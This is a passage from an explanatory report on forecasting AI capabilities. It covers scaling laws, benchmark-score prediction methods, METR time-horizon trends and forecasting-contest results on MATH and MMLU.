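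Schaeffer and colleagues removed some of the jumps in multiple-choice results by switching to the Brier score, a smoother metric, calculated by summing the squared errors over all the options. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without the model getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is better, though neither model's answers depend on the question. Smooth progress on such a metric may partly reflect this kind of improvement, in which case it is little help in predicting when the model will start answering correctly.

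Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to set up their training. Their scores on adding numbers longer than those in training fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous metric. A forecast for a single new model would then have two peaks, one for success and one for failure, and its average could be a score that hardly any model gets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside AI models, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not all of them. Part of its evidence comes from sudden changes during single training runs, which are not quite the same as jumps between model sizes.

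The metric explanation helps forecasters most when someone can measure the smooth quantity and knows how to convert it into task success. The final jump in task success can still be harmful, because an attack on a computer network usually fails if only nine of its ten steps work, and getting the tenth right can make it succeed.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, even though the answer is often a single token and errors can't multiply over many steps. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traced the difficulty to the wrong answer options, as described above for MMLU. The paper followed the score through each stage of its calculation, for five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute.

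The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between this probability and compute. The next step divides the probability by the total for all the listed options, and after that only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The last step marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability, which weakened the correlation further.

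In an invented example, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. The correct option has 57% of the total for the four options, and the model is marked right. A larger model gives the correct option 10%, one tempting wrong option 12%, and the other two 1% each. The correct option's share falls to 42% and the model is marked wrong, although its probability for the right answer has more than doubled. This is plausible because the probabilities of right and wrong options did tend to rise together as compute grew.

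Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably cancel these shifts, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and for a given probability on the right answer, those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude. Using the Brier score hardly helped, because it still depends on the wrong options, even though it can make a curve look smoother. Shifts among wrong options probably account for many of the multiple-choice failures in Owen's tail.

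### Predicting from general ability

Scaling fits usually relate a score to compute. This works poorly across developers because some get much more out of the same compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaced compute with a measure of general ability derived from scores on ordinary benchmarks.

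Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so the eight scores contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, condenses the scores into a few weighted averages, called components, that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

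Their law has two parts:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

S stands for a model's three component values and C for its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some use compute more efficiently. The logistic function σ turns log-odds back into a score, and β and α vary by task but not by family. To predict a score, a forecaster needs only S, which comes from the model's published benchmark results, so the method can cover models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret.

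Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute that one of Meta's Llama 2 models would need to match it. For a word-unscrambling task that others had classed as emergent, their curve gives scores of 1.6% at 10^22 FLOPs, 11% at 10^23, 47% at 10^24 and 87% at 10^25. This rise would look like a jump with only a handful of models, but with dozens in between it looks like a steep but ordinary S-curve.

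The hardest test was to fit the curve only to models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predict the scores of stronger ones. For arithmetic tasks the limit was a quarter of that, because many of the fitted models would otherwise have had nearly perfect scores. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted curves and promised to check them against later models. By 1 September they had 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The changelog of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* dates the update to 25 September.

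The table below gives the typical error in points, as the square root of the average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than a plain average does:

| Task | Ability fit, existing models | Ability fit, newer models added | Compute fit, newer models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 11 | 25 |
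| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 10 | 35 |

The registered curves predicted the newer models' scores well. Adding those models raised the error slightly on the two language tasks and lowered it slightly on the arithmetic tasks, perhaps because many of the newer models scored near the top of the scale on arithmetic. General ability predicted scores much better than compute did on every task.

However, the researchers registered the relation between benchmarks, not the date or the compute at which a model would reach some score. When Llama 3.1 came out, they needed its results on the ordinary benchmarks to predict its score for word unscrambling. Such a prediction is useful to someone who has a new model and wants to know what else it can do. To forecast the scores of next year's models, the researchers would first have to forecast general ability, and any error in that forecast would carry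 over into the result.

Ruan and colleagues also backtested the method on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, for example to operate software. They hid the best-performing tenth of the models and predicted their scores from the rest. The error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the hidden models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was hidden. These results are impressive, but they come from three predictions, two of them for GPT-4. The method also predicted the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. On GSM8K, its typical error for scores with this prompting was 7 points, compared with 19 for a fit based on compute.

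The predictions did worst on a task of converting words into phonetic symbols, where they missed by about 31 points, no better than a fit to the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their ordinary benchmarks covered the necessary skill. Predictions of a specialised dangerous skill, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, could fail for the same reason if a developer based them on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge scores.

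### How many tasks scale smoothly

The four tasks in the table were already known for their jumps, so success on them is weak evidence of how often scaling fits work in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had reported a simple relation between pretraining loss and task scores, by the shape of that relation. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to interpret, had no trend, or stayed flat before improving suddenly.

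The 39% figure and Epoch AI's finding that over half of tasks were predictable to within 10% measure different things. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a task follows a straight line once the loss has been transformed, and did not measure how far off a forecast would have been. They count a task with no trend as a failure, though a forecast of "no change" could be accurate to within a few points. They also count a breakthrough as a failure, though an S-curve might predict it if the scores of the fitted models had begun to climb. Still, the 39% figure is a good reason not to assume from one clean curve that the next task will have one too.

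Small changes to the set-up could also change the shape of a scaling trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down pattern in the other, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, had no visible trend in the study whose models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading-comprehension test, measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

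Lourie and colleagues allow that better technique might solve some of these problems, and a newer paper by two of the same researchers and others partly supports them. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. Its accuracy depended on the rigorous tuning mentioned above. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings such as the learning rate at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so some irregular trends in earlier studies may come from poorly tuned small models.

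That test covered only loss, though, and predicting task scores from loss is still the weak step. The paper relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. If so, a developer that keeps its data fixed can at least compare training methods by their loss. It still can't predict what abilities a model with lower loss will have, and the researchers say that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in scores but don't eliminate it.

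### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

All of these methods need models that have started to improve at the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a jump in scores while every available model still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. So they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, found where the jump occurred for each amount, and extrapolated to predict where it would occur without fine-tuning.

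They described the jump as a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is the slope of the climb. E is the loss at which the climb begins, and it depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + c

For the forecast, D shrinks to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss at which the jump began, and the predictions did so on all four benchmarks. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. On the Llama 2 scaling curve, which they used for another forecast, a difference of 0.15 separated a model with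 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion.

Snell and colleagues left out more of the stronger versions to measure how early the method would have worked. It could predict the jump from models with up to 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If a developer's largest training run grew fourfold every year, a fourfold lead in compute would give a year's warning and a twofold lead would give six months. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's HumanEval prediction, which extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute but only covered problems that small models could sometimes solve.

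They also made one forecast for models larger than any they could test. The largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that models of the same kind would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training such a model on the same data. Meta's next flagship had 405 billion parameters but different training data, so its results can't confirm or refute the forecast.

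The method would be awkward to use for dangerous abilities because it needs at least a few hundred examples of the task, which would be hard to obtain and risky to keep for some weapons-related tasks. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well when an agent has to combine many skills. Public tests of the method on frontier models from 2026 are hard to find.

### Hindsight and familiar models

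Ruan and colleagues' backtests show how much hindsight can help. They say they used three components because three covered about 97% of the variation and gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. With two components, the typical error on three-digit subtraction would have been 60 points instead of 13, and with four it would have been 22. On AgentBoard, two components would have done better than three. A forecaster working before the stronger models existed could not have used their scores to choose the number of components. Testing several methods side by side, as Pimpale and colleagues did with six, shows some of how much the results depend on the method, but researchers still have to choose which methods and benchmarks to include. Ruan and colleagues' registered test on 20 newer models is more convincing because the three components were already fixed.

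Even that test used models much like the ones in the fit. The test models came out within about four months of the forecast, and most belonged to families or followed training recipes the researchers already knew. Ruan and colleagues say they had not tested the method on models with further fine-tuning or with much more computing time per answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, eleven days after the researchers stopped collecting models.

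## Trend extrapolations for AI agents

Scaling fits require a model's compute or its results on other benchmarks, and forecasters rarely have either for next year's best models. They can instead plot past results against release dates and extend the line. Two groups did this for AI agents in early 2025, and enough time has passed to compare their trends with later results.

### From release date to benchmark score

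Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score, then used one to forecast three agent benchmarks about eleven months ahead. Each method starts from a model's training compute or its release date, and predicts the score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One measure is the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, which is central to Ruan and colleagues' method. The other is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The site converts these votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

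The route through the rating has two steps:

rating = c·date + d

score = σ(e·rating + f)

The letters c, d, e and f are fitted constants, and σ again turns log-odds into a score. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the S-curve to all models, assuming that rating and score are related in the same way for strong and weak models.

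Suppose the best rating is 1,280 and rises by 10 points a month, which gives a forecast of 1,400 in a year. If the log-odds of solving a task equal 0.02 × (rating − 1,320), the forecast score rises from 31% to 83%. If the rating falls 20 points short of the forecast, at 1,380, the score will be 77%, about six percentage points lower than forecast.

The backtest used 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the next one, then refitted with that group added to predict the one after it, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, again as the square root of the average squared error. A value of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

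| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date did poorly alone but gave the two best results when combined with a measure of ability. Pimpale and colleagues chose the rating for their real forecasts even though the principal component had done slightly better. Nearly every public frontier model had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the component. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 is also too small to mean much, because each group contained only a few frontier models.

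The backtest only weakly supports an eleven-month forecast about agents. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and its benchmarks consist of questions and short instructions, not tasks that take a long series of actions. Chat ratings are also an imperfect guide to how well models perform as agents. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating as GPT-4o (1,284 and 1,285), but it solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' own tests, compared with 21% for GPT-4o.

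### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low-elicitation forecasts, they ran 17 models themselves in a simple set-up with a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had tuned their software to the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public system known to use it.

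The researchers made only a low-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because they relied on METR's scores for eight models. METR had not spent much effort on elicitation, and no public high-effort results existed.

Epoch AI gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which allow a comparison with the January forecasts. The errors in this table are for the high version where there is one:

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Outcome | Error | Error in log-odds |
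|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 points | −0.46 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | +16 points | +0.85 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | +0.40 | not applicable |

The forecast was too high for software engineering and too low for hacking and machine-learning research. The typical error on the two percentage benchmarks was 12 points, compared with 9.5 points in the backtest, but with only two results that difference could easily be chance.

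Elicitation probably accounts for part of the RE-Bench miss, because the forecast was based on low-effort results and the outcome was the best score available. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers' low forecast was 27 points too low but their high forecast was too high, so publishing only the low one would have made them appear to underestimate progress. The RE-Bench miss is still large. The best score in the researchers' data was 0.51, and they expected a gain of 0.22, but the actual gain was almost three times that.

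The low forecasts are harder to score because the best public scores reflect much more effort. A fair test would run the newer models in the same simple set-up.

Elicitation may also help explain the Cybench result. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their low- and high-elicitation forecasts were only 11 percentage points apart for Cybench, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified, and suggested that few people had yet tried to get high scores on Cybench. A trend fitted to such scores can't account for the gains developers may make once they start trying.

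The S-curve may have forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified because it assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems between 5% and 10%. Rescaling the curve to a ceiling of 90% to 95% lowers the forecast from 87% to between 78% and 83%, although a proper refit would also change the curve's slope. However, Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held scores down to about 80%, and suggests that the models may just have fallen short or that the miss may be random.

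Pimpale and colleagues also warned that reasoning models might not follow their fitted trends. Only two of their 17 models, o1 and o1-mini, had been trained to reason at length, and the others had improved mainly through pretraining. The researchers expected any resulting error to make their forecasts too low. The forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning and better elicitation both raise scores, so their effects can't be separated in these results.

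### When agents reached the forecast levels

The same study also forecast when agents would reach a score of 90% on two of the benchmarks and the human-expert level of 1.0 on RE-Bench:

| Level | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

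These are the high forecasts for the first two benchmarks. With low elicitation, the dates were January 2028 and June 2027.

The clearest result is for RE-Bench, where the best score had passed 1.0 by the end of 2025, roughly a year before the central forecast of December 2026. The forecast interval contained the outcome, but it spanned almost eight years, so this is only weak evidence that the method is accurate. An interval that wide would also have been little help to a safety team deciding when to start work, and a team that relied on the central forecast would have been about a year late.

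A well-dated first score of 90% is hard to find for either of the other benchmarks, but their scores at the end of 2025 can be compared with the forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts of 87% for January 2026 and 90% for March 2026 imply a score of 80.9% around October 2025. The actual score reached that level by the end of December, at most about three months late. On Cybench, interpolating in log-odds between the forecasts of 66% for January 2026 and 90% for December 2026 gives a score of 82% in July 2026. The actual score reached 82% by the end of 2025, at least six months early. These dates are approximate because the researchers calculated their score and date forecasts in slightly different ways.

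The intervals stretch much further to the late side than to the early side. This is reasonable, since there is a limit to how early a result can come but not to how late. It doesn't mean that late results are more likely than early ones.

### METR's time horizons

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified stop being useful once scores approach the maximum. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, though measuring a long horizon requires long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and about 30 hours.

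METR had skilled professionals do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length, and estimated the length of tasks without a usable human time. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For every agent, the researchers fitted

P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the agent has a 50% chance. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, it has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

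To find the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon and the release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

The first version of the paper estimated that horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, and a revised version gave 207 days. The researchers trusted this growth rate more than the horizon estimated for any single model. If their tasks were unusually hard for AI, all the horizons would be too short, but the growth rate could still be right.

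Kwa and colleagues also noticed that recent progress looked faster. The newest models lay above the long-run line, and the doubling time for 2024 models alone was 104 days. They had much less confidence in this recent trend because it came from only six models. They wrote that training models to act as agents might have caused the acceleration, and that this was more likely to be a lasting change than a one-time boost.

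"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" extrapolated when AI agents would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The long-run trend put this between late 2028 and early 2031, and the 2024–2025 trend gave a 50% probability that it would happen in 2027 or early 2028. Neither period has arrived, but the doubling time also implies a horizon for every earlier date, so the trend can be compared with measurements made after the paper was published.

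### The trend after one year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's later task set. Its successor Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for that date is

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes. The actual horizon was 3.8 times the forecast, an error of 1.9 doublings. The slow trend doesn't reach 12 hours until March 2027, so the result came 13 months early.

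The size of the miss depends heavily on which years go into the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January 2026, reports doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Applied to the same starting point, the three doubling times give very different answers:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon on 5 February 2026 | Trend reaches 12 hours | Trend reaches 167 hours |
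|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours | March 2027 | May 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.2 hours | June 2026 | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 14.8 hours | January 2026 | December 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was more than a year ahead of the 207-day trend, four months ahead of the 131-day trend, and about a month behind the 89-day trend.

However, the two faster trends couldn't have served as forecasts in February 2025, because METR calculated them in January 2026 from data that included models released during most of the forecast period. The 104-day trend, which gives 10 hours, is a fairer comparison because it was already in Kwa and colleagues' paper. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the possible faster pace as a doubling every four months, which gives about 7 hours. A forecaster who extrapolated from the recent models would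 have done much better than one who used the long-run trend, but would still have guessed too low.

In early 2025 there were good arguments for both windows. The long one contained more models, so it was less sensitive to one unusually good or bad result. The short one gave more weight to current training methods, but forecasters using it could mistake a lucky run of results for a new trend. Averaging the two forecasts would have hidden the disagreement over whether developers had changed how they improve models.

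The assumed doubling time matters more than the starting horizon over long periods. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, a doubling time twice as long would delay a one-month horizon by 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years.

### How much of the miss comes from measurement

Starting the forecast from a single model adds uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Even from a start of 106 minutes, the slow trend gives 5.6 hours for February 2026, less than half the measured value. Starting from the long-run line would lower the forecast, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above that line.

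METR also changed its tasks between the forecast and the result. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, after METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher recent ones make growth look faster than it did on the old tasks, where the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

The old task set avoids this problem. METR measured 56 minutes on it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. The 207-day trend gives 140 minutes for that date, so the result was about seven months ahead of the trend on the original tasks too. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this comparison can't rule out the 207-day trend. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a broader figure of roughly sixfold growth in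 the nine months after the original paper, compared with about 2.5-fold under the 207-day trend. It also warns that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

METR had few tasks of the right length to make its time-horizon estimates more precise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's data. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

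Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of even the larger set, so small changes in the analysis made a big difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. A term in the calculation had made each model's success curve too shallow, which for strong models moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes it, but the 60-minute starting point and the doubling times of 131 and 89 days predate it. The correction affected earlier models less and doesn't seem to have changed the long-run trend much. Poleg's *Old/New* gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's later results file.

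An odd result in the METR analysis shows how fragile the estimate was. When the researcher altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The human completion times are also noisy, and those for the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates. METR's lowest estimate, which adjusts for this noise and excludes the public tasks, was 5 hours and 9 minutes, though METR considers the adjustment very uncertain.

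Even that estimate is well above the 207-day trend's 3.2 hours, so that trend still underestimated progress. But the result would then be almost five months ahead of the trend instead of thirteen, and slightly below the 131-day trend's 6.2 hours. The available measurements are therefore much better evidence that progress beat the 207-day trend than they are for any particular faster rate.

More fundamentally, a doubling of task length may not always represent the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that human completion time is a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, near the bottom of that range. If the kink means that models crossed the range unusually easily, part of the apparent acceleration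 since 2023 could come from the tasks rather than from faster progress. The kink wouldn't explain the growth from 1 hour to 12 hours, which happened entirely above the range.

### Horizons beyond 16 hours

By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An August copy of the tracker still listed this as the latest update and had no measurements for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

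It is difficult to settle which trend is right because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the best models' time horizons beyond 16 hours. From 60 minutes in February 2025, the 89-day trend passes that limit in February 2026 and the 131-day trend passes it in August 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' compute. Testing that prediction will require longer tasks.

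*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable values but also removes the strongest recent models, so a trend fitted this way could miss a further acceleration.

A newer forecast used a different kind of time horizon, for tasks that a model must answer without first reasoning in writing. The researchers fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026, and their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model came close to saturating their tasks. The model therefore passed the 7-minute mark more than a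 year early, and may already have reached the level they expected at the end of the decade.

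## Forecasting contests on maths and knowledge tests

Participants in a forecasting contest can use any method and any information, rather than the single formula of a trend line, and the organisers combine their answers into one forecast. Several contests since 2019 have included questions about AI benchmarks, usually with prizes for accuracy. The best-documented questions are about MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems for which a model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

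### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and one of the creators of MATH, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, he chose Something Something v2, which tests recognition of actions in short videos, and a test of robust image recognition. In the robustness test, an attacker makes small changes to pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection to fool the model.

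The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, with larger payouts for the later dates. About 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was only about $20 per question.

MATH was new, and the best model solved only 6.9% of its problems. Accuracy had risen so slowly with model size that the benchmark's creators thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high and doubted that his own range would have reached 50%.

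The first results came in June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Robust image recognition | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

The MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Measured in log-odds, the forecasters predicted only about a quarter of the progress since the contest opened. Their forecasts for later years implied that models would reach 50.3% around May 2025, almost three years later than Minerva did.

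Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low. A single date is an unreliable test when best scores jump like this. But the timing mattered only for the first date. In 2021 the forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

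The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated group would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But progress on the two language benchmarks is probably correlated, so missing both is somewhat weaker evidence of poor calibration.

Robust image recognition was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety. The evidence for that is weak, since this was a single small miss that fell within the forecasters' interval.

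### Surprising progress or poor forecasters

The miss on MATH could mean that progress was surprising or that the forecasters did a poor job. Steinhardt discussed what to conclude from it in a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). The contest's setup may also have contributed. The pay was low, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, so some intervals were narrower than the forecasters wanted.

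Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions for the contest, ran into this limit on some questions but not on MATH for 2022. He later called his MATH forecast quite poor. He thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have shaped the distribution freely. On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that more freedom would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

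Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI. They predicted the MATH score for 2026, using software that didn't limit how wide their forecast could be. Minerva scored 50.3% four years before that, which was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. So the interface and the low pay may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but they don't explain much of the miss on MATH.

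### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd, but none had registered forecasts that could confirm this. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes how he and his research group made them in a one-hour meeting.

For MATH he used three lines of reasoning:

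1. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would give 85%, but progress on a benchmark usually slows after a first big jump. He guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier speed, which gave 71%.
2. He listed the ways in which someone could improve on Minerva and estimated the gain from each. This also gave a median of 71%, provided that a large developer tried.
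3. He counted how often developers had published major language models and maths papers, and put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

His combined median was 71%. The Metaculus crowd forecast 74%, so he raised his median to 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

For MMLU he began with a model that didn't exist. The record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, but Minerva did much better on the 19 of the 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics. A model with the strengths of both would score

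67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Further expected improvements brought his median to 82%.

The next table compares his medians with Hypermind's, as they stood when he wrote:

| Forecast | Median | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Steinhardt | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 | −0.17 |
| MATH, Hypermind | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| MMLU, Steinhardt | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 | +0.33 |
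| MMLU, Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +0.88 |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. His MMLU forecast was also closer than a blogger's forecast of GPT-4's score, made about seven months later.

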